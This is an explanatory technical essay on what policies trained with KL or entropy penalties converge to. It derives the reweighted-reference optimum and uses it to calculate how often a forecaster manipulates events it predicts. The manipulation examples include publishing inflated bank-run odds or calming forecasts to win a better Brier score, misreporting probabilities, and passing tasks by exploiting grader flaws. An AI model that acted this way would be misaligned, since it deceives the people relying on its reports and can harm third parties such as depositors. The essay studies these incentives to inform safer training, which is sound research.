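# What policies trained under KL and entropy penalties converge to, and how much they manipulate

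## What trained policies aim at and what counts as manipulation

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces outputs, a person or program grades them, and training makes the well-graded ones more likely. Developers use it to turn language models, which start out as predictors of text, into assistants and problem-solvers. Sometimes the grade depends on something the outputs can influence, such as a user's mood or a market price. The system can then get a better grade by changing that thing, and some writers on AI safety have long argued that training may therefore teach it to manipulate.

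Arguments about manipulation usually describe the behavior that earns the highest possible reward. Much real training optimizes a different objective, because developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the system strays from the model they started with or when its outputs vary too little. The penalty changes how much manipulation to expect, and in simple cases one can calculate the change.

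### Policies, rewards and penalties

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output or action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The reward is a number that grades an output. In a game or control problem, each action changes the situation for the next one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual setting for chat models, which is simpler because the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the whole reply counts as one action, and that action receives a single reward.

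Most of this training uses policy-gradient methods, which sample outputs from the current policy, compare each output's reward with an average, and adjust the model's parameters to make above-average outputs more probable and below-average ones less probable. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a version popular for reasoning models, the average is taken over several outputs for the same prompt. All these methods reinforce only outputs that the policy samples. A trick with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt will probably never appear in a million attempts, and if it doesn't, its reward has no effect, however large.

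Without a penalty, such training aims for the policy with the highest expected reward, called the unregularized optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, for a language model, this policy puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or splits it among texts that tie for the best score. This is true even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward, because any probability left on a lower-scoring text reduces the expected reward. Milder forms of this collapse, with less fluent and more repetitive output, have appeared in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

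Diversity is therefore one reason for a penalty, and stability is another. The reward is often a learned approximation of human preferences, and a model trained too hard to maximize it can start repeating itself, switching languages or reasoning fluently to badly wrong answers, to take some of Lambert's examples. Developers also trust the model they already have and want to keep most of it, because it writes well and they know its habits.

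They keep a frozen copy of that model as the reference policy, written π0, and use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence to measure how far the trained policy has moved from it. Each output sampled from the trained policy has one probability under that policy and another under π0. The divergence is the average log of the ratio of the first to the second, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

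Suppose the reference policy answers "yes" 10% of the time and "no" 90%, and training moves it to an even split. Then

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats.

A policy that always answers "yes" has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.303 nats, from the reference policy. If the reference policy never answered "yes", the divergence of any policy that sometimes did would be infinite. The divergence also depends on which of the two policies is the reference. Moving from the even split to 10/90 gives a divergence of 0.368 nats.

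The training objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where β is the penalty strength. If "yes" earns a reward of 0.2, "no" earns 0, and β is 0.1, then keeping the reference policy, which answers "yes" 10% of the time, gives a net value of 0.02. Answering "yes" half the time gives 0.10 − 0.051 = 0.049. Always answering "yes" gives 0.20 − 0.230 = −0.030, which is worse than not training. The policy that maximizes the objective, called the regularized optimum, is the reference policy reweighted exponentially by reward, and it answers "yes" about 45% of the time.

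Some recipes use an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. Entropy, the average negative log-probability of a policy's samples, measures how spread out its choices are. A fair coin has 0.693 nats of entropy, a 10/90 coin has 0.325, and a coin that always lands heads has none. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, up to a constant. For example, the KL divergence of the 10/90 policy from an even split is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

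Neither device is used in all training. Lambert reports that a KL penalty is still the most popular regularizer in training on human feedback as of 2026, but that many recipes for training reasoning models omit it.

### A forecaster that can move the event

Forecasting is a convenient test case because its reward is simple. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model takes a question about a future event and outputs a probability p. The reward is −(p − y)², the negative of the Brier score, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *FutureWorld* (2026) combines the same reward with GRPO and real-world outcomes, and its forecasts generally improved over eight consecutive days of training.

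The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the highest average score by reporting its true probability, provided the report does not affect the event. If an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an average score of −0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives −0.25.

The proviso fails whenever people act on forecasts. A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing the activity it described. They give everyday examples of both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. When a site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, and the visitor watches it. When an app predicts that a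 road will be empty, drivers take that road and fill it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds the example of election predictions, which influence turnout.

Morgenstern was too pessimistic. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, will come true even after it is published. If there are several fixed points, something must determine which one the forecaster publishes.

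Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three self-fulfilling forecasts. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their chosen response curve, publishing 10%, 60% or 90% makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The average Brier rewards are −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09 respectively. A proper scoring rule gives a higher average reward when the outcome is nearly certain, whether that outcome is a run or no run. This is harmless when the forecaster cannot affect the probability, but here the forecast changes it. A forecaster that would otherwise have published 60% gains 0.15 by publishing 90%, and the bank probably fails. It would gain as much by publishing 10% and calming readers, because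 the score contains no term for the bank's survival.

A forecast that is not a fixed point can score even higher. Under the same curve, a forecast of 100% produces a run with probability 94.6% and scores −0.054, so the highest-scoring forecast is slightly inaccurate as well as destructive. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that score-maximizing forecasts are generally inaccurate in this way.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways to get a good score learning and steering. Learning means predicting the world better as it stands, and steering means changing the world so that it is easier to predict. Whether steering can improve the score during training depends on the setup. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes forecasting agents that train on resolved questions, whose answers already exist, so no forecast can change them. With live questions, steering is possible in principle if someone sees the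 forecast and acts on it before the outcome is settled. The bank case assumes that the forecast is published, readers respond to it, and the reward depends on what happens next.

### Telling manipulation from error

Manipulation has no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts proposed definitions by whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it does so with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it causes harm. For a forecaster, a narrower, behavioral definition is enough, in which manipulation means choosing an output because of its effect on the thing being scored.

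This definition does not require harm, covertness or falsehood. A forecaster that publishes 10% because calm depositors are easy to predict is manipulating, even though the bank survives, the newspaper prints the number, and the forecast comes true.

What counts as manipulation depends mostly on what "because" means. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers one way to make it precise, which is that an agent intends an outcome when that outcome is instrumental to the result it is after. This can be tested without looking inside the system, by changing how its outputs influence the world and checking whether the outputs change to match. One could seal the forecasts until the event is over and compare them with published ones. A difference alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because an honest forecaster also has to revise its number when publication will alter the odds. The sign of manipulation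 is that, when the forecaster can influence the event in more than one way, it favors whichever effect brings the most reward. This doesn't require planning, since training may have reinforced forecasts of 90% simply because they kept getting more reward.

Honest error can look very similar to manipulation from outside. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasters trained on outcomes may drift toward 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data, probably a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. A manipulator's forecasts are extreme too, but the overconfident model would be just as extreme in a sealed forecast, where extremity gains it nothing. The two problems need different remedies, since early stopping may help with overconfidence, whereas a steering forecaster is responding correctly to a reward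 that favors steering.

Influence can also be benign. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) mentions a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. The system is meant to make its own predictions false by getting drivers to brake.

To measure how often a policy manipulates, we need to label individual outputs. An output counts as manipulative if its effect on the event earns it more expected reward than the honest output. The extra expected reward is the manipulation gain, Δ. In the bank case, where the honest forecast is 60% and the manipulative one is 90%, Δ is 0.15. A starting model may produce some manipulative outputs before reward training, perhaps by imitating manipulative text; Carroll and colleagues note that language models pick up such behavior from the internet. The base rate, b, is the share of the reference policy's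 outputs that are manipulative.

### Incentives and dispositions

An objective creates an incentive for a behavior if the behavior would raise the reward, while a trained policy has a disposition toward the behavior if it behaves that way at some rate. Krueger and colleagues add a step between the two. They call an incentive present if the behavior improves performance, revealed if the learning algorithm would pick the behavior up given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner does it.

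They built a small prediction problem to separate these. The learner predicts two random numbers, both centered on zero, so the honest prediction is zero for each. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable on the next step, which lowers future error. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. When an outer loop periodically replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best, many runs began to exploit it, even though the measure of error had not changed. This deliberately simple problem shows that an objective alone does not determine what a learner will do.

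A policy can also fail to pursue an incentive because of limited data, too little training, low capacity or convergence to a local optimum, as Carroll and colleagues note. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that many current models probably finish training without learning various rewarded hacks because they never tried them during exploration. Conversely, a model that imitates manipulative text is disposed to manipulate even without an incentive to do so.

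An argument from the exact optimum can mislead because the exact optimum doesn't depend on how likely each behavior was before training. If publishing 90% earns the highest reward by a thousandth of a point, the optimal policy always publishes 90%, whether the starting model did so half the time or one time in a million.

When developers train with a KL or entropy penalty, an incentive to manipulate may shrink, persist or change form. It may shrink until the trained policy manipulates hardly more often than the reference policy did, because the gain is too small to outweigh the penalty for departing from that policy. It may persist if Δ is large relative to β, or if developers have dropped the penalty without saying so. It may change form because a penalty for unusual outputs is small for outputs the starting model was already likely to produce. For example, a bank forecaster that would never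 say a collapse is certain might still learn to report a plausible 90% when its honest estimate is 60%.

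## Deriving the regularized optimum from the training objective

When "yes" had a reward of 0.2, "no" had a reward of 0 and β was 0.1, the regularized optimum answered "yes" about 45% of the time, up from 10%. That figure comes from a formula that applies to any set of outputs and any reward.

### From the objective to the formula

Fix one prompt, so that a policy π is just a list of probabilities π(y), one for each possible output y. Let r(y) be the average reward that output y earns. The training objective is

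J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)),

where Σ means adding over all outputs. The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference policy.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the maximum with calculus. The probabilities must add up to one, so raising one output's probability means lowering another's. At the best policy no such transfer helps, and therefore a little extra probability must be worth the same amount on every output. Differentiating J with respect to π(y) gives that worth as r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) − β. The final β is the same for every output, so the condition becomes

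r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) = c, for every y,

with c still unknown. Solving for π(y) gives π0(y) exp((r(y) − c)/β). Since the probabilities add up to one, exp(c/β) has to equal Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), and the regularized optimum is

π\*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

There is only one such policy because J is strictly concave, meaning that it curves downward in every direction.

In the example, "yes" has weight 0.1 × e² = 0.739 and "no" has weight 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Z is their sum, 1.639, and the share of "yes" is 0.739/1.639, or 45.1%.

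Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly for a language model. Fortunately it cancels when we compare two outputs:

π\*(y1)/π\*(y2) = π0(y1)/π0(y2) × exp((r(y1) − r(y2))/β).

The new odds are the old odds times a factor that depends only on the reward gap divided by β. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes nothing. Multiplying the reward and β by the same number also changes nothing, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes, so a value of β is uninformative without the scale of the reward.

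The derivation needs Z to be finite, which is guaranteed if the reward has an upper limit. It also assumes that the policy puts no probability on outputs that the reference policy never produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an output with π0(y) = 0 keeps probability zero whatever its reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) make the same point about groups of outputs in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*: reweighting a frozen reference policy can preserve or rebalance the kinds of behavior already in it but cannot add a new kind.

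The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman (2026) credits Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) with its use in control theory in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, and writes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### The objective as a distance from the target

A second derivation avoids calculus and gives more information. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π\* and rearranging gives

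r(y) = β log π\*(y) − β log π0(y) + β log Z.

Now substitute this for r(y) in the objective. The two terms in log π0(y) cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π\*(y)) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*. So π\* is the unique maximizer, and the maximum value is β log Z. Dymetman shows that this property of KL divergence is enough to prove the result.

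Two divergences are in play here. The penalty in the objective measures distance from the starting model, while the divergence in the identity measures distance from the target. The example makes the difference concrete, with β log Z = 0.0494:

| Probability of "yes" | KL from π0 | KL from π\* | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (untrained) | 0 | 0.294 | 0.0200 |
| 45.1% (π\*) | 0.408 | 0 | 0.0494 |
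| 50% | 0.511 | 0.005 | 0.0489 |
| 100% | 2.303 | 0.797 | −0.0303 |

In each row, the objective equals 0.0494 minus a tenth of the policy's distance from π\*. The policy that always answers "yes" earns the highest reward but is further from π\* than the untrained policy is.

So maximizing the penalized reward and minimizing the distance to π\* are the same problem. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) adds that the gradients also agree up to the factor β, so an exact gradient step on the objective is also a gradient step on that distance. Even if Z is unknown, the difference in penalized reward between two policies gives how much closer one is to π\*, so *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses penalized reward to compare training methods.

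All this assumes that the KL penalty is in the objective, a point the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* stresses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that even when the code includes the penalty, the way GRPO usually adds it produces biased gradients, which do not optimize the intended objective.

The optimum also depends on the direction of the divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for the penalty KL(π0, π), which averages over the reference policy's samples. It is βπ0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. With the example's numbers, this policy answers "yes" 59% of the time, compared with 45% under the usual penalty.

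### Entropy bonuses

For an entropy bonus, let π0 be uniform over k possible outputs. Then KL(π, π0) = log k − H(π), where H is entropy, and the objective becomes expected reward plus β times entropy, minus the constant β log k. Every output starts with the same weight, so the optimum is simply

π\*(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Σ exp(r(y′)/β),

where y′ runs over all outputs. This is the softmax function, and its use as a policy is standard in reinforcement learning.

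In the example, an entropy bonus with β = 0.1 leads to "yes" 88% of the time. The reward and the penalty strength are unchanged, but the penalty no longer depends on how rarely the original model answered "yes". The difference can be much larger for a language model, because a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, while an entropy bonus only encourages variety, and bizarre text counts toward variety as much as ordinary text.

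*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) decomposes the negative KL divergence into the policy's entropy plus the average of log π0(y) over the policy's outputs. A KL penalty is therefore equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a reward for outputs that are likely under the reference policy π0.

Some recipes use both devices. For a KL penalty of strength β and an entropy bonus of strength η, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum is proportional to

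π0(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(y)/(β+η)).

The entropy bonus flattens the reference policy and weakens the reward's effect. If the KL penalty and the entropy bonus both have strength 0.1, the example policy answers "yes" 48% of the time.

### Strong and weak penalties

As β grows, r(y)/β shrinks toward zero for every output, all the exponential factors approach one, and π\* returns to π0.

As β falls toward zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward outputs among those the reference policy can produce. For an output whose reward is lower than the best by a gap g, the probability relative to a best output is multiplied by exp(−g/β), which goes to zero however small g is. Outputs that tie for the best have no gap between them, so this factor is exactly one and they share the probability in the same proportions as under the reference policy.

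If β is set to zero from the start, the objective has no unique optimum when several outputs tie for the highest reward, because every way of dividing probability among them gives the same expected reward. Shrinking β toward zero instead selects the policy that keeps the tied outputs in the same proportions as π0.

Ties are common because many tasks give a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Suppose a starting model fails 80% of the time, solves the task honestly 19% of the time, and passes by exploiting a flaw in the grader 1% of the time. Training with β = 0.1 multiplies the weight of every passing output by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Failures fall to roughly 0.02% of outputs, while honest solutions rise to 95% and exploits to 5%. The resulting distribution is almost exactly π0 conditioned on passing, which is what one would get by sampling from the starting model and discarding the failures.

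The exploit is now five times as common, but the ratio of honest solutions to exploits is still 19 to 1, as it would be at any other β. Training has removed the failures without favoring either way of passing. The highest possible reward alone does not determine this ratio, since a policy that always exploits the flaw and one that never does both score 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case on a language model with three billion parameters. They trained it to output 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model had favored. The formula explains a preference for 1, but it also implies that 1 and 2 should keep their original ratio. The runs that ended with only 2 did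 not preserve that ratio, so the training process caused part of the collapse.

Still, the target strongly influenced the outcome. The researchers changed the reward so that each less likely correct answer earned a bonus of β times the log of how many times less likely it was. According to the ratio formula, this makes all correct answers equally probable, and many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

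### Small gaps in reward

When rewards differ, the exponential can make a slightly better output nearly certain. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. The better one is 1.1 times as likely under π\* at β = 1, 2.7 times at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor exceeds 10⁴³. Shah and colleagues trained with values from 0.05 to 1, so published experiments range from mild reweighting to near-total concentration of probability on the better output.

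If the higher-reward output starts out less likely, it becomes the more probable one only when the reward gap exceeds β times the log of their original probability ratio. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, an output with reward 0.75 was initially about 6.7 times as likely as one with reward 1. The two should be equally probable at a penalty strength of β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13, and the simulated policies did switch from the first output to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

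Researchers sometimes seem to disagree about whether a penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that it does, because every output that the reference policy can produce keeps a nonzero probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that expected reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only opposes it. Both claims are correct, because an output can keep a nonzero probability as small as 10⁻⁴³ and still almost never be sampled.

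The disagreement about what causes the loss of diversity is more substantial. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the direction of the divergence that training minimizes, KL(π, π\*), which lets a policy concentrate on some likely regions of the target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible policy can match the whole target in either direction, so the first question is whether the target itself is diverse. They are right about the exact optimum, but the direction matters when the policy cannot match the target or training stops before reaching it.

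*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) extends the argument from single outputs to strategies, defined as groups of reasoning attempts that the same training updates strengthen or weaken together. On mathematics problems, these groups roughly match recognizable solution methods. Under the paper's theorem, when a policy chooses among strategies with a KL penalty, the best strategy gets at least a given share of the probability, for any share close to one, once its lead in reward divided by β passes a finite threshold. The ratio formula gives that threshold. A strategy that starts with 1% of the probability reaches 99% when its lead is 2 ln 99, or about 9.2, times β. That lead is 0.92 at β = 0.1 and less than 0.01 at β = 0.001.

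This result depends on treating a strategy as a single choice with a single reward. Suppose two solution methods are equally common at the start, and one is correct 61% of the time and the other 60%. If the policy can choose only the method, then at β = 0.001 its target favors the better one by e¹⁰ to 1. If the policy can instead assign a separate probability to each complete solution, it can drop the wrong solutions within each method, and its target then divides the probability between the methods 61 to 60. Real training falls somewhere between these cases, depending on how precisely the model can predict which attempts will succeed.

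In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly, including in runs with a KL penalty. They attribute the drop to the model losing strategies it needed for other problems. Reaching π\* cannot explain it, because the expected reward of π\* on the training problems is at least as high as that of π0. The experiments are evidence that a penalty can fail to stabilize training, but they don't show policies settling at the regularized optimum.

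### Reading the target as a conditional distribution

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and the regularized optimum as the posterior.

Rejection sampling, which draws samples and discards some of them, can sample from π\* exactly. The sampler draws outputs from the reference policy, keeps every output with the top reward, and keeps any other output with probability exp(−g/β), where g is how far its reward falls below the top. In the example, it keeps every "yes" and 13.5% of the "no" answers. Out of 1,000 samples, about 100 "yes" and 122 "no" answers remain, so "yes" makes up 45% of them.

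For some rewards the evidence has a plain meaning. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and with β = 1 the regularized optimum is the original model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. More generally, they introduce a yes/no variable for whether an output y is "optimal". They shift the reward so that it is never positive, and the variable is then yes with probability exp(r(y)). The KL-penalized objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that an output is optimal, and maximizing such a bound is a standard way to approximate a posterior.

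Korbak and colleagues use this view to distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to approximate the right one. If a forecaster manipulates because π\* does, the developers chose the wrong target, and better optimization won't fix it. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little help in choosing β. It also doesn't explain why, as Bai and colleagues observed, reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. Korbak later made conditioning on evidence about preferences the general theme of his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024).

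*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) builds a safety proposal on a related idea. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world, or at least of the part that shows up in its training data. A prompt conditions the model on an observation, and the model infers what else must be true if that observation occurred. For example, if we learn that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we infer that it is there today. They list reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, alongside prompting, as a way to get such conditional predictions. If they are right, one could predict a trained model's behavior from what the original model predicts given a high reward. They are unsure whether the predictive view is the best one for models trained on human feedback.

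### When the reward depends on luck

The conditional reading is exact if the output fully determines the reward, as when a fixed reward model scores a finished text. It fails if the same output can receive different rewards by chance, because training and conditioning treat that variation differently.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to choose either of two options. One always earns 0.5. The other earns 1 with probability 40% and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 0.4. Let β = 0.1. The training objective contains only average rewards, and the weights in π\* are therefore

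- sure option: exp(0.5/0.1) = e⁵ ≈ 148
- gamble: exp(0.4/0.1) = e⁴ ≈ 55.

The regularized optimum chooses the sure option 2.7 times as often. Now apply the rejection procedure to what actually happened, keeping each attempt with a probability proportional to exp(reward/β). The weights become

- sure option: e⁵ ≈ 148
- gamble: 0.4 × e¹⁰ + 0.6 × e⁰ ≈ 8,811.

Among the attempts that survive, the gamble is 59 times as common. The regularized optimum exponentiates the average reward, exp(E[r]/β), while conditioning on success averages the exponentiated reward, E[exp(r/β)]. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and extra variability in the reward makes it larger, so conditioning on success favors risky options.

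The two rules differ because conditioning selects for lucky outcomes as well as for outputs. Suppose a policy could choose both the output and the outcome, with a KL penalty for departing from the natural odds of each. Its optimum would follow the second rule, because making the gamble more likely to succeed would be worth the added penalty. A real policy controls only its output. Training doesn't change the odds of each outcome given the output, so those odds cancel out of the divergence, and the optimum follows the first rule.

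For the same reason, when rewards are pass/fail, weakening the penalty leads to conditioning on passing only if the output fully determines whether it passes. If two equally common outputs pass with probability 90% and 60%, conditioning on a pass gives odds of 1.5 to 1 between them for any β. Under π\*, the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, at β = 0.1, and they grow without limit as β falls.

Forecasting rewards always depend on luck in this way, because the event is still uncertain when the forecaster answers. In the earlier example, the event has a 70% chance that the forecast cannot influence, and an honest 70% averages −0.21 while an exaggerated 90% averages −0.25. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the regularized optimum gives the honest one 1.5 times as often. Conditioning on a good score instead makes 90% the more common answer by 2.2 to 1, because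 the event usually happens and the 90% forecast then scores better. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty by making it score best on average, and this incentive is lost when answers are selected for high scores after the fact.

The choice of training method can therefore matter even when two methods look equivalent. Fan shows that KL-regularized reinforcement learning has the same target as reward-weighted fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own samples, each weighted by exp(r/β). This equivalence holds when the output alone determines the reward. If developers instead use the score each forecast happened to receive, the weighted samples follow the second rule, and the fine-tuned forecaster learns to exaggerate.

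The Bayesian reading works if we condition on approval by a judge instead of on a good result, where the judge knows each option's average reward and approves with probability proportional to exp(E[r]/β). But the original model has never observed such a judge. What it knows about successful forecasters describes people who were often lucky, so it is the wrong guide to how a forecaster trained on average reward behaves.

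## Calculating how often a regularized forecaster manipulates

We can use the formula for π\* to calculate how often a trained forecaster would manipulate, given the manipulation gain Δ, the base rate b and the penalty strength β. A natural baseline is a forecaster that maximizes its score with no penalty. Several papers derive what that forecaster reports.

### Forecasts that maximize the score

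Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies an event whose probability moves toward the forecast. If the event would otherwise have probability q, publishing a forecast p changes the probability to αp + (1 − α)q, where α, between 0 and 1, measures the forecast's influence. Reporting q is honest because it leaves the probability at q. Chan proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule and any influence above zero, reporting q is not even a local optimum unless q is 0%, 50% or 100%. A small misreport that pushes the event toward certainty raises the score by more than the slight loss of accuracy lowers it.

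Under the Brier score with α = 0.4, if an event has a 60% chance of happening, the forecaster's best report is 80%, which raises the chance to 68%. If the event starts at 70%, the best report is 100%. When α is above 0.5, the best report is always 0% or 100%.

Chan also lets the user audit the forecaster and fine it for misreporting. Larger fines move the best report closer to q, but with a strictly proper scoring rule no finite fine makes q itself optimal. In the model, q does become optimal if the user instead pays a flat fee and relies on the audit alone. This requires an auditor who can tell how far a forecast was from q, and Chan concedes it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

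In another of Chan's models, extreme forecasts push the event's probability back toward 50%, as when voters stay home because their candidate looks certain to win. Reporting q there usually moves the probability away from q, so counting every report other than q as manipulation is too strict. Oesterheld and colleagues instead use fixed points as the standard of honesty, and they bound how far the best report can be from the probability it produces. For a yes/no event and the Brier score, this error is at most L × |p − 0.5|, where p is the best report and L is the largest change in the event's probability per unit change in the forecast. With L = 0.4, the error can reach 20 percentage points. This happens when the fixed point is two thirds, where the best report is 100% but the event happens 80% of the time.

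A different scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small if the event has only two outcomes and a bound on L is known. Any rule with this guarantee must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. If there are several fixed points, the rule still favors either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulation of 948 random linear responses with five outcomes, the distance between the best Brier report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases.

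Another idea is to ask for forecasts conditional on how people respond. A forecast of infections changes the number of infections because governments react to it, but a forecast of infections *given* a lockdown may not. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that this guarantees that a correct forecast exists. The forecaster may still not give it. In their example, an outcome has a 50% chance under option 0 and 25% under option 1, and a decision-maker picks the option with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to option 0 and an average Brier reward of −0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for option 0, the decision-maker picks option 1 and the average reward rises to −0.19, and the false forecast is never tested because nobody takes option 0.

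### A worked example

None of these results includes a penalty for leaving a reference policy. To add one, take Chan's drift model with q = 50% and α = 0.8, so that after a report p the event has probability

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The only fixed point is 50%. The average negative Brier score of a report p has two parts,

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)),

where the first is the cost of inaccuracy and the second is the cost of an event that is hard to predict. An honest 50% is perfectly accurate but leaves the event as unpredictable as possible, and it earns −0.25. A report of 100% gives the event a 90% chance and earns −0.01 − 0.09 = −0.10. The manipulation gain Δ is therefore 0.15. A report of 0% earns the same as 100%, and b can count both.

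The two parts also explain one remedy that Boeken and colleagues propose, which is to penalize the forecaster only for an estimate of the inaccuracy. Reporting 100% would then score 0.01 less than reporting 50%. The estimate requires observing at least two outcomes under the same forecast, which is impossible for a single bank run. Their other remedy rewards the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker.

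Now let the reference policy make the manipulative report with probability b and the honest one otherwise. Under the regularized optimum their relative weights become 1 − b for honesty and bE for manipulation, where E = exp(Δ/β), so the share of manipulative forecasts is

share = bE / (1 − b + bE).

With Δ = 0.15 this gives:

| β | b = 10% | b = 1% | b = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.2% | 0.0001% |
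| 0.1 | 33% | 4.3% | 0.0004% |
| 0.04 | 83% | 30% | 0.004% |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 77% |

The unregularized optimum would manipulate 100% of the time in every cell. At β = 0.1, that prediction is far too high for a model that initially manipulated 1% of the time, but at β = 0.01 it is almost exactly right. The same numbers apply to the bank forecaster choosing between an honest forecast of 60% and a manipulative one of 90%, because Δ is also 0.15 there.

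The scoring rule also matters. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the log of the probability it gave to what happened, the best report in this example is about 96%, and it scores 0.23 more than the honest report. Strictly proper rules can produce different forecasters even without steering. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), training runs that differed only in which of five such rules they used produced models with different strengths, and the log-trained model was the best calibrated.

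### Where manipulation becomes the majority

Since training multiplies the odds of manipulation by E, manipulation reaches half of all forecasts at

β = Δ / ln((1 − b)/b).

For b = 1% this crossover is 0.15/4.6, or about 0.033. For b = one in a million it is 0.15/13.8, or about 0.011. Making manipulation 10,000 times rarer in the starting model lowers the crossover by only a factor of three.

Making manipulation rare in the reference model gives little protection because the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio. A policy that always makes a report with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model receives a penalty of 13.8β, and one that always makes a one-in-a-hundred report receives 4.6β. Each further factor of ten in rarity adds 2.3β. At β = 0.02, filtering the training data until the reference model manipulates a tenth as often offsets only 0.046 of extra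 reward.

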